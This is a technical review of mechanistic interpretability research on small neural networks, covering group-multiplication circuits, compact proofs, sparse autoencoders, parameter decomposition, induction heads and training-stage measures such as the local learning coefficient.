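Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them in a way that can always be undone. Researchers have also trained similar networks on more complicated groups, but disagreed about the algorithm those networks learned. Much of the work used the group S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the single rearrangement, xy, that has the same effect as applying both. Unlike in addition, the order of x and y matters, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

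Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks trained to multiply group elements use a generalised form of the Fourier algorithm. Every group has representations, which assign a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). These matrices replace the rotations used in modular addition. On this account, the network embeds x and y as matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer.

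In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is the set you get by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed element. In S₅, an example is the set of 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 3. In their account, each neuron barely activates when the correct answer belongs to its coset. Otherwise it activates and raises the logits of the candidates outside the coset. Together, many such neurons give one candidate the highest logit.

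They supported this account with causal interventions, such as swapping the two embeddings or replacing ReLU with the absolute value. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups except the trivial ones, so the coset algorithm is impossible. The mean accuracies over 128 runs were:

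| Change to the network | Addition modulo 53 | S₅ (Stander and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 99.69% | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |

Every change affected both groups in the same direction. These results hardly support the coset account, because networks that cannot use cosets pass the same tests, though opposite results could have counted against the account.

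### Turning the accounts into proofs

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at how the neurons fit together. In the circuit that is easiest to describe, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each object. Rearranging the objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. The researchers call such a collection a ρ-set. Each neuron handles an ordered pair of vectors, b and b′, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. Together they give a candidate z the score

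−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

where the sum covers all pairs, a is a fixed vector and x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. If z is the correct answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every object in place. Any other candidate moves some objects, and the sum works out as a penalty for the moves, so the correct answer scores highest.

The score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹. A network that followed the formula exactly would therefore give the correct answer the same lead on every pair of inputs, and a researcher could find that lead from a single pair. This makes a compact proof possible:

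1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the trained network.
2. Run the idealised network on one pair to find the correct answer's lead.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones on each pair.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, each with 128 neurons. Running every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and gave a bound of 100%. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. Its bound was near 100% for roughly half the networks (at least 95% for 45 of the 100) and 0% for most of the others.

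A similar proof based on cosets gave an accuracy lower bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without a bias term for this test, since the coset account doesn't mention one, but the bound was still 0%. The idealised coset networks scored the correct answer above the others, but by a margin much smaller than their possible difference from the real network. The researchers built no proof from the representation account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box.

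The ρ-set account also explains a puzzling result from the earlier work. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations that seem equally complex, yet Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common one and ten for the rare one, so a circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one. Across all the representations of S₅, the size of the smallest ρ-set predicts which ones networks learn more often, which supports the account independently of the proofs.

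The ρ-set bound failed in some networks because the vector a varied between neurons, and in others because some of the pairs were missing. Either irregularity invalidates the argument that one pair of inputs can stand for all the others. The 55 networks without these irregularities had an average bound of 91.7%. Wu and colleagues say that trying and failing to prove bounds showed them their understanding was incomplete. Ablation might not have revealed this, since a partly wrong explanation can still predict an ablation's effects.

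The proofs partly settled the dispute by providing strong evidence for the ρ-set account in about half the networks, which the interventions could not do for any account. They do not refute the coset account, because a vacuous bound may only mean the proof was too pessimistic, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong. Both earlier observations hold in all 100 networks, and Wu and colleagues prove that an embedding with both properties must have the form the ρ-set account describes. The earlier researchers were right about individual neurons, but neither account fully explained how the neurons work together.

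### Why proofs are hard to scale

So far, the proof saves little time in absolute terms. In theory, the time for an exhaustive check grows with the cube of the group's size and the time for the ρ-set proof with its square, but on S₅ the exhaustive check took only three times as long. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the search for the explanation. The researchers' program ran the search several times on each network and kept the explanation with the best bound. This adds to the total time but does not make the guarantee less reliable, because the proof does not assume that the explanation is true.

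The results vary between groups too. Wu and colleagues' explanation did not hold for 48% of the networks they trained on S₄ (rearrangements of four objects), or for 78% of those they trained on A₅, which contains half the elements of S₅. They also tried to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its correctness, but got no meaningful result.

Larger networks have a more basic problem, which Gross and colleagues encountered even with a single attention head. Any explanation leaves small errors that look like noise. In a real network these mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless someone can show why it doesn't occur. If 100 independent errors are each plus or minus 1, their total is typically around 10, but the proof must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately,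 the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. But each proof in these studies took a lot of mathematical work, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. It proposes deriving them from a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on the model's activations. With an added training penalty, the crosscoders retained a significant share of the model's performance when each neuron used only its most important feature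 on each input, though this measurement does not yet provide a guarantee.

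## Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition on known circuits

Automated circuit search was of little use on modular addition because researchers had to choose the units, such as heads or neurons, beforehand. Decomposition methods learn the units from the network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's activations into directions from a large learned dictionary, and parameter decomposition breaks up its weights. Researchers have tested both on induction. They have rarely tested either on modular addition, although it would be a demanding test because the network's sine and cosine waves are spread over many neurons.

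### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE takes an activation vector x from the network, converts it into a longer list of numbers f, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

With a function such as ReLU for σ, the entries of f cannot be negative and most of them are zero. Each entry is the activation of one latent (also called a feature), and each column of W_d is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives the training loss as

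L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S(f) grows with the number or size of the active latents, and λ sets the price of activity relative to reconstruction error.

Neither term depends on what the network does with x, so an SAE can reach a low loss with a dictionary that does not match the quantities later layers compute with. Researchers have added other measures, including the eight in the benchmark suite SAEBench. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that nobody has said what these measures are jointly supposed to establish. They evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that some scored well on existing measures even though their dominant latents, which contribute the largest share of the activation, were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Most existing measures miss this because they weight all latents equally. They add that researchers can check directly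 whether each latent stands for a single concept only where they know all the concepts in advance, as they do for a synthetic task but not for a large language model.

### A perfect dictionary that hides the algorithm

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. The p = 113 network places each number on a circle at each of five frequencies. If the circles are equally large and at right angles to one another, the embedding of a number consists of five cosines and five sines.

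One dictionary represents the ten cosine and sine waves with 20 directions. Each wave needs two, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, because activations cannot be negative. At most 10 of the directions are active at once. Another dictionary has 113 directions, one for each number, and only one is active at a time.

| | Waves | One direction per number |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 20 | 113 |
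| Active at once | at most 10 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average sum of activations | about 6.4 | about 2.2 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their activations. An SAE can also easily learn it. The dot product of a number's embedding with itself is 5, and with any other number's embedding it is at most about 2.6. These are the same sums as the scores of correct and incorrect answers in the Fourier account. If the encoder computes these dot products and subtracts 3, ReLU leaves only the correct latent active.

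Yet this dictionary is a lookup table, in which adding 5 to a number turns off one latent and turns on another. The activations don't show that going from 3 to 8 is the same operation as going from 60 to 65. The dictionary of waves does show this, because adding 5 rotates each pair of coordinates by an angle that doesn't depend on the starting number, and the network relies on that rotation. The lookup table's 113 directions still lie on the circles, so a researcher who suspected a rotation could find it by plotting them, but an SAE is supposed to reveal such structure to people who don't already suspect it.

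Real SAEs behave somewhat like this on a single circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* shows SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on points from a circle. With more latents, each fires on a shorter arc, and the total loss falls slightly. The paper warns that an SAE might use latents to tile a manifold in this way, leaving fewer for rarer features.

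Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the two solutions capture and tiling. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curved structure and is active everywhere on it, while in tiling each latent detects one region. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on synthetic data built from known shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Capture worked best with about four latents active at a time, and worse with fewer or more. In language models they mostly found a mixture of the two solutions, with many redundant latents that are only partly selective.

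They object that SAEs scatter the geometry of activations across latents, but they do not conclude that SAEs have failed, since an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve that geometry somewhere. To recover it, they look for groups of latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. On the synthetic data, these groups matched the known shapes. They also suggest that tiling explains why SAEs trained from different starting points often learn different latents, because a circle can be divided equally well in many ways.

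### What has been tried on addition

Nobody appears to have published a study that trains an SAE, a crosscoder or a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input) on a modular addition network. This gap is strange because the network is small enough to collect its activations on every possible input, and Nanda and colleagues had described its waves by early 2023, before most of the current work on SAEs. It is an open question whether an SAE would find the waves, the lookup table or something in between.

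*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) runs a test of this design, but on a different method. That method builds a matrix of how similarly the network's outputs on different inputs respond to small changes in the weights, and the paper compares the matrix's main directions with Fourier features. One test network is an MLP that uses all the frequencies. The other is a one-layer transformer, trained on half of the pairs, that uses only a few frequencies. Which ones it uses depends on the random seed, so each trained network needs a separate reference. The paper calls the Fourier features ground truth, but for the transformer they come from an inferred account of how the network works.

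For transcoders, the closest test uses ordinary addition in a large language model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) starts from a circuit that other researchers had located in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. It consists of 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, whose activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as the numbers increase. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowers the model's accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 23.6%. The paper examines three transcoders trained on that layer:

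| Transcoder | Latents | Latents selected for addition |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own | 262,144 | 50 |
| LlamaScope, smaller | 32,768 | 48 |
| LlamaScope, larger | 131,072 | 87 |

The selected latents have the same periods as the neurons, which agrees well with the reference circuit, though it took more latents than there were neurons. Matching periods cannot distinguish waves from a lookup table, because a latent that follows a smooth wave of period 10 and one that fires only for numbers ending in 7 both repeat every ten numbers. To separate them, one would have to look at the shape of each latent's response within a single period.

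### Transcoders that compute something else

An SAE that divides a circle among many features, each covering one arc, still describes the activations correctly. A transcoder can fail more seriously, because it replaces part of the network's computation and may compute the right output by a different method from the network's.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this on a model whose mechanism is built in. The model outputs the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU neurons per number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional latent that activates on this one input and produces its output. The original model does not treat that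 input specially, so the latent describes a mechanism the model does not have.

Such latents appear only when the training data repeat an input and the loss penalises activity. Memorising an input takes one active latent, while the faithful solution takes three. The same reduction in active latents favours the lookup table in modular addition. In this example, Olah removed the extra latent by also training the transcoder to match how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, but some of the remaining latents were then slightly wrong. He asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

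Cross-layer transcoders have another shortcut. Their latents can write to several later layers, so they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of true-or-false logic with a known mechanism. Induction is also a chain that such a method could flatten, but its steps take place in attention heads, and these transcoders model MLP layers.

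### Induction features in attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers instead. They concatenated the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, and trained an SAE to reconstruct the resulting vector. Each latent's direction has one section per head, and comparing the norms of these sections gives an estimate of which heads produce that latent.

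In a two-layer model, one latent fires on the second occurrence of a token whose first occurrence was followed by "board". If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the latent fires on the later "black" and raises the logit of "board". The researchers checked this by comparing the latent with a simple rule that detects the pattern. Strong activations almost always fitted the rule, but weak ones included some false positives. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the rule applied but the latent stayed off. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for a different token.

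Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such latents, each for a different next token. The SAE thus recovered what the induction heads write, in units that people can read. It did not recover the general rule of induction, which works for any token, but represented it as a long list of separate cases. This is partly because they studied the heads' outputs, which have to differ for each copied token. The general part of the mechanism lies in how queries match keys, which they say their SAEs leave unexplained.

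The SAEs proved more useful for finding differences between heads. Researchers had wondered why models have several heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 Small, for example, has two induction heads in layer 5, numbered 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten latents most closely tied to each. The latents for 5.1 fired mainly where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in "A B C ... A B", while those for 5.5 fired mostly where a single token matched.

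They then tested this without the SAEs. On repeated random tokens, they measured each head's attention to the token that induction predicts. For head 5.1, this was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 for longer matches. For head 5.5, it was already about 0.7 when one token matched. They also took real passages with a long match and replaced one token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

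These tests make the result convincing because it holds even if the SAE describes the layer poorly. They also add to the reference circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that both induction heads in their two-layer model match on several tokens, whereas the two heads in GPT-2 Small have different roles.

The same SAEs helped fill a gap in the published account of another circuit, which GPT-2 Small uses to identify indirect objects. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom were cooking, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once, here "Anna". Earlier researchers had found that induction heads signal where the repeated name first appeared, but not how they represent that position. Three latents in layer 5 suggested that the signal is whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of the two attention layers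 that contain induction heads with their outputs on very different sentences that kept only this property. The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

The layer 5 SAE's reconstruction recovers 85% of the loss that the model incurs when the layer's output is set to zero. This baseline is generous because zeroing a whole layer does a lot of damage. A dictionary that misses the remaining 15% can still suggest good hypotheses, but it does not fully explain what the layer does.

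### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set three requirements for the parts. They must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple. Their method, SPD, meets the last requirement by writing every weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

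W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each part c measures how much of the direction V_c is in its input and writes that amount along the direction U_c. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

SPD trains a small network to estimate which parts an input needs. The network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1.

1. Compute g for every part on the current input.
2. Multiply each part by a random number between its g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays fully on, and a part with g = 0 may end up anywhere from off to fully on.
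3. Run the network with these altered weights and penalise any difference from the original output.
4. Penalise large values of g, and any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

The random numbers in step 2 make the test much stricter than removing every part that seems unnecessary. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so SPD has to count both as important.

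Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small artificial networks with known mechanisms, such as one that stores more features than it has dimensions. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two harder networks on which an earlier method struggled. None of these networks was trained on modular addition, and nobody seems to have applied parameter decomposition to a network that was.

The random multipliers should help against lookup tables, but in modular addition this would depend on the matrix. The embedding matrix has a separate column for each number, so it is exactly the sum of 113 parts, one per number. On any input only one part is active, and the other 112 contribute nothing whatever their multipliers are. SPD would therefore favor these parts over the waves. That result would not really be wrong, because an embedding matrix is a lookup table. In a later matrix that takes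 the embeddings as input, parts made for other numbers would also respond to the current one, because the embeddings of the 113 numbers share ten dimensions and overlap. Turning those parts on at random would spoil the output. So if parameter decomposition can recover the waves, it should do so in these later matrices.

### The induction test

Christensen and Smith (2025) ran the induction test in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Their transformer has two attention layers with one head each, no MLP layers, and a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. They trained it on sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special token s occurs twice in each sequence, once at a random position and once at the end, and the network has to predict m, the token that followed the first s.

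Christensen and Smith also changed how SPD computes importance, by letting the function that predicts it depend on the other tokens in the sequence. In the original method, each part's importance at a position depends only on the activation there, so the same token would get the same score wherever it appeared. That is a problem for this task, because the key at the first s matters in a way that other keys do not.

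SPD could use up to 100 parts for each matrix. It ended up with very few:

| Matrix | Parts used in total | Where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | 1 | m |
| First layer, key | 1 | mainly the first s |
| First layer, value | 1 | the first s |
| Second layer, query | 1 | the final s |
| Second layer, key | 1 | m |
| Second layer, value | 11 | m, about five at a time |

The minimal account of induction predicts these positions. Christensen and Smith suggest that the last matrix needs more parts because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The matrix did not use one part per token, as a lookup table would. That fits the argument about overlapping inputs, since 128 tokens have to share 16 dimensions.

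The researchers support this account with the structure of the task and with interventions. In their view, the task cannot be solved without first moving information from s to m and then from m to the final s. When they ran the network on only the parts that SPD marked as important, its predictions hardly changed (a divergence of about 0.0001). When they removed the position information from the first-layer query at m, the attention from m to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.09, which indicates that the head finds the previous token by position. They acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

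However, the decomposed network's attention pattern in the first layer differs noticeably from the original, with an average divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second. The difference may be harmless because only the attention from m matters for this task. A head with no active query parts spreads its attention evenly, and the output loss would not penalise this at the other positions.

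A bigger limitation is that the network can do its task without general token matching, the most distinctive part of induction. With one query part and one key part, the second head's attention score is the product of one number from the current position and one from the earlier position. The current token can then only strengthen, weaken or reverse a fixed ranking of the earlier positions. This is enough to find the position that follows a special marker, but not to match any of 128 tokens with its own earlier copy, which is what the heads studied by Elhage and colleagues do. The test therefore shows that SPD can recover the connection between two heads, but not that it can recover general token matching, which would need many more parts in the second layer's queries and keys.

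SPD can also produce parts that reproduce the original network's output without reflecting how the network computes it. Christensen and Smith encountered this problem when they decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Two sentences require only a small fraction of the weights, so the unneeded parts could take on new computation, such as writing the word "golf" directly in the last layer, while all the parts still added up to the original weights. To prevent this, they added a loss that replaces only a random subset of layers with their decomposed versions. A shortcut in one layer then fails whenever that layer is not replaced or the others behave normally. The published settings for the induction model do not include this loss, but that model's training sequences were far more varied, which makes such shortcuts harder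 to sustain.

### Adversarial ablation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to SPD. The method still multiplies unimportant parts by random numbers, but it also uses gradient ascent to search for the multipliers that change the output most. A decomposition that works only under typical ablations should fail this test. The paper cites the induction result as earlier work, but it evaluates the new method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, not on induction or modular addition.

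Without a reference circuit, the researchers rely on other checks. The model uses an average of 205 parts per token, out of nearly 10,000 that are ever active. Its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84 when the unimportant parts are multiplied at random, and 2.84 is roughly the original model's loss after 27% of its training. Against an adversary, the decomposition holds up moderately well for 20 steps of search, with a divergence of 0.83, but the divergence reaches 25 by 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness would be desirable, so it is unclear how much of this divergence is a failure.

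They also test for lookup tables in a way that doesn't require knowing the true mechanisms. If a method splits real mechanisms into ever narrower cases, it should use more parts whenever more are available. They varied the number of available parts eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The stable count is some evidence against splitting, though the parts could still be the wrong ones.

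The paper does examine one half of the induction circuit, previous-token attention. The decomposition attributes this behaviour to one query part and one key part, each spread across several heads, although one head in the model's second layer looks like a typical previous-token head. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, and removing any other query part had no comparable effect. Removing the interaction between the two parts eliminated this attention in every head where it was substantial. Christensen and Smith's network could not have shown a similar spread across heads, because it has only one head in each layer.

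## Measurements during training: stages, learning coefficients and progress measures

Most of the methods covered so far examine a trained network. In developmental interpretability, researchers measure a network repeatedly during training and look for structure in how it changes. If a circuit forms over a short period, a bend in the curve of some measurement may show when it formed, and perhaps which components belong to it.

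Induction and modular addition suit this approach because both abilities appear fairly suddenly during training and researchers already know which circuits to look for. This prior knowledge also weakens the evidence for the approach, since recognising a known circuit in a training curve is easier than discovering an unknown one.

### Progress measures for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues based their measurements on the Fourier account. Once they knew the five key frequencies of their p = 113 network, they measured how much each copy saved earlier in training already relied on those frequencies.

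Each logit depends on a and b, so a Fourier transform can split it into 12,769 wave components. According to the Fourier account, ten combinations of these do the work: cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at each of the five frequencies. This gives two progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily while the visible behaviour seems to jump:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only those ten functions and a constant. It falls as the Fourier circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself.
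- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose those ten functions and keep everything else. It rises as the network comes to depend on the Fourier circuit for answers it had previously memorised.

Excluded loss relies on the assumption that memorised answers are spread thinly over all the components. If the spread were even, the ten functions would hold less than 0.1% of the memorised part, and removing them would hardly affect it.

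The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the training data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The sudden improvement on the test pairs therefore comes late, when the circuit is largely in place. Until then, the memorised part presumably still adds wrong scores on pairs the network has not seen. Nanda and colleagues attribute the clean-up to weight decay, which penalises large weights, because the Fourier circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. The total size of the weights drops sharply during the clean-up.

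Neither measure can give advance warning, because both depend on the key frequencies, which the researchers learned from the finished network. Restricted loss also can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. The pizza has an extra factor that depends on a−b. Keeping only the functions of a+b replaces that factor with its average, about 0.64, so the result looks like a slightly weaker clock.

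### The local learning coefficient

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which can be measured without knowing the network's mechanism. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics.

Let w* be the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as

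V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula has an additional logarithmic factor.) Halving ε leaves a fraction 2^−λ of the volume. Here are three possible losses for a network with only two weights, x and y, which are both zero after training:

| Loss near the trained weights | λ | Volume left after halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 50% |
| x² + y⁴ | 3/4 | 59% |
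| x² | 1/2 | 71% |

In the last row, y has no effect on the loss, so the network behaves as if it had one weight. A low LLC means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Researchers call such a landscape degenerate and treat the LLC as a measure of the model's complexity. The more familiar Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has rank one in both of the last two rows, so its rank can't distinguish a weight that matters slightly from one that doesn't matter at all.

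Nobody can measure such a volume directly for millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling:

1. Start at w* and take small steps that reduce the loss, adding random noise to each step and pulling the weights gently back towards w*.
2. Average the loss over the places visited.
3. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the result by nβ.

The estimate is nβ(E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*)), where ℓ is the loss, E the average over the samples, n the number of data points, and β a setting that controls how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. A more degenerate landscape makes it easier for the sampler to find low loss, which lowers the estimate. For the first two losses in the table, perfect sampling without the pull towards w* would give exactly 1 and 3/4.

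The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues report that the estimates are nevertheless stable if the pull towards w* is strong enough.

### Five stages of a small language model

Their language model has about three million parameters, two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLP layers. It resembles Redwood's model but is a different network with different head numbers. Papers on it use a colon in these numbers, as in 1:6.

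The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where it briefly stops rising or falling. The plateaus divided the run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention heads during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
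| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved with more context |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The match with LM4 is good, because the two induction heads' attention to the right tokens increased during that stage. The match with LM3 is less clear, because the previous-token heads' scores rose during both LM3 and LM4. In LM2, some first-layer heads had already begun attending more to the previous token, and the heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to read one another's output. The plateaus therefore mark real changes in the model, but they do not divide the circuit's formation into two distinct steps.

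The LM5 stage covers two thirds of training. Hoogland and colleagues detected no changes during this stage, but they don't claim that none occurred. Their measurements were mostly designed to find structures that other researchers had already described.

They also can't fully explain why the LLC falls during LM3. The fall means the model became simpler while it was acquiring a new mechanism, whereas in the theory's standard examples, complexity rises each time the loss improves. They suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible.

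Similar stages appeared when they trained the model from other random starting points. They also found five stages in a much smaller transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its context, and again they could not identify anything that matched the fifth stage.

### One coefficient for each head

A single learning coefficient for the whole model can show when something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the coefficient for individual heads, letting only one head's weights vary at a time. It also measures the loss on different kinds of data. A head that helps mainly with computer code, for example, should have a higher coefficient on code than on ordinary text.

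They tracked this coefficient for every head in the same three-million-parameter model and sorted the curves automatically by shape. The resulting groups matched the types they had assigned from attention patterns and ablation. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common token combinations. This supports using the coefficient as a measure of complexity, because a short rule takes less information to specify than a long list.

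The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost identical coefficients at the end of training, but on computer code the coefficient of 1:6 was significantly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition that occur in code. To check, they looked at the passages where removing each head did the most damage, and those for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters. They also report that the curves correctly show the two heads developing at different times.

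The prediction about code, which came from the coefficient, is better evidence than the grouping because it concerned a property the researchers had not used to classify the heads, and ablation then supported it. The result resembles Kissane and colleagues' finding that two induction heads in GPT-2 Small divide the work, though those heads differed in how many tokens had to match.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues found a previously undescribed circuit. They measured each head's learning coefficient on text that contained only simple token combinations and was generated by a one-layer model. From LM3 onwards, several first-layer heads seemed to lose information about these combinations, although ablation showed that they still helped to predict token combinations in general. The researchers suspected that these heads had begun to supply information to the second layer. Path patching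 supported this for head 1:5, which closes brackets. By the end of training, this head depended on the first-layer heads when brackets were nested but hardly at all when they were not. Some of this reorganisation took place during LM5.

The researchers can't guarantee that the estimated values are accurate for transformers, but they believe that heads with higher estimates really are more complex.

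### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, asked how each head responds when the training data shift slightly towards a particular kind of text. They call this response a susceptibility. It is the rate at which the typical cost of disturbing a head's weights changes as the data shift. They prove that it equals a covariance, so they can estimate it by sampling around the trained weights without training the model again. For one token in its context, it is

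χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where L is the loss on all the text, ℓ is the loss on that token, and only the chosen head's weights vary.

When the sampler disturbs an induction head in the Dursley example, the disturbances that raise the overall loss may raise the loss on the second "ley" even more. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict "ley". If the same disturbances made "ley" more likely, χ would be positive, which would suggest that the head makes "ley" less likely.

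The researchers calculated χ for every head on 20,000 tokens from each dataset. They then used principal component analysis, separately for each layer, to find the main ways the heads varied together. The first component explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. It was the same for all heads and mainly reflected where words begin and end.

The second component explained only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it picked out the induction circuit. Five heads had positive weights: the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, and head 0:5, which attends to the current token. The other eleven heads had negative weights. Among the tokens, the component contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. It picked out this circuit in all four training runs.

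### Recognising a circuit that already had labels

The agreement is unlikely to be luck. Since the first component gives all eight heads in a layer the same sign, the second must give them mixed signs. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups. If all were equally likely, the correct split would appear in both layers about once in 16,000 tries, but it appeared in both in every run.

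Hindsight is harder to rule out, because the 2024 study had already labelled these heads in the first run, and Baker and colleagues used those labels to interpret the component. Someone without them would have had to judge whether a pattern with 0.39% of the variance was a circuit or a minor by-product of something else. The interpretation is less certain when the labels fit less well, as with the third component. Three of its five positively weighted heads were known to help match brackets, but the role of another is unclear, and the researchers say only that the component seems somewhat related to brackets.

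The boundary of the known circuit was also somewhat flexible. Baker and colleagues count head 0:5 as part of the induction circuit, although the idealised version has no current-token head. Redwood found in its own model that induction heads rely on first-layer heads that attend to the current position, which is a good independent reason to include 0:5. But a negative weight for 0:5 would have fitted the minimal account equally well.

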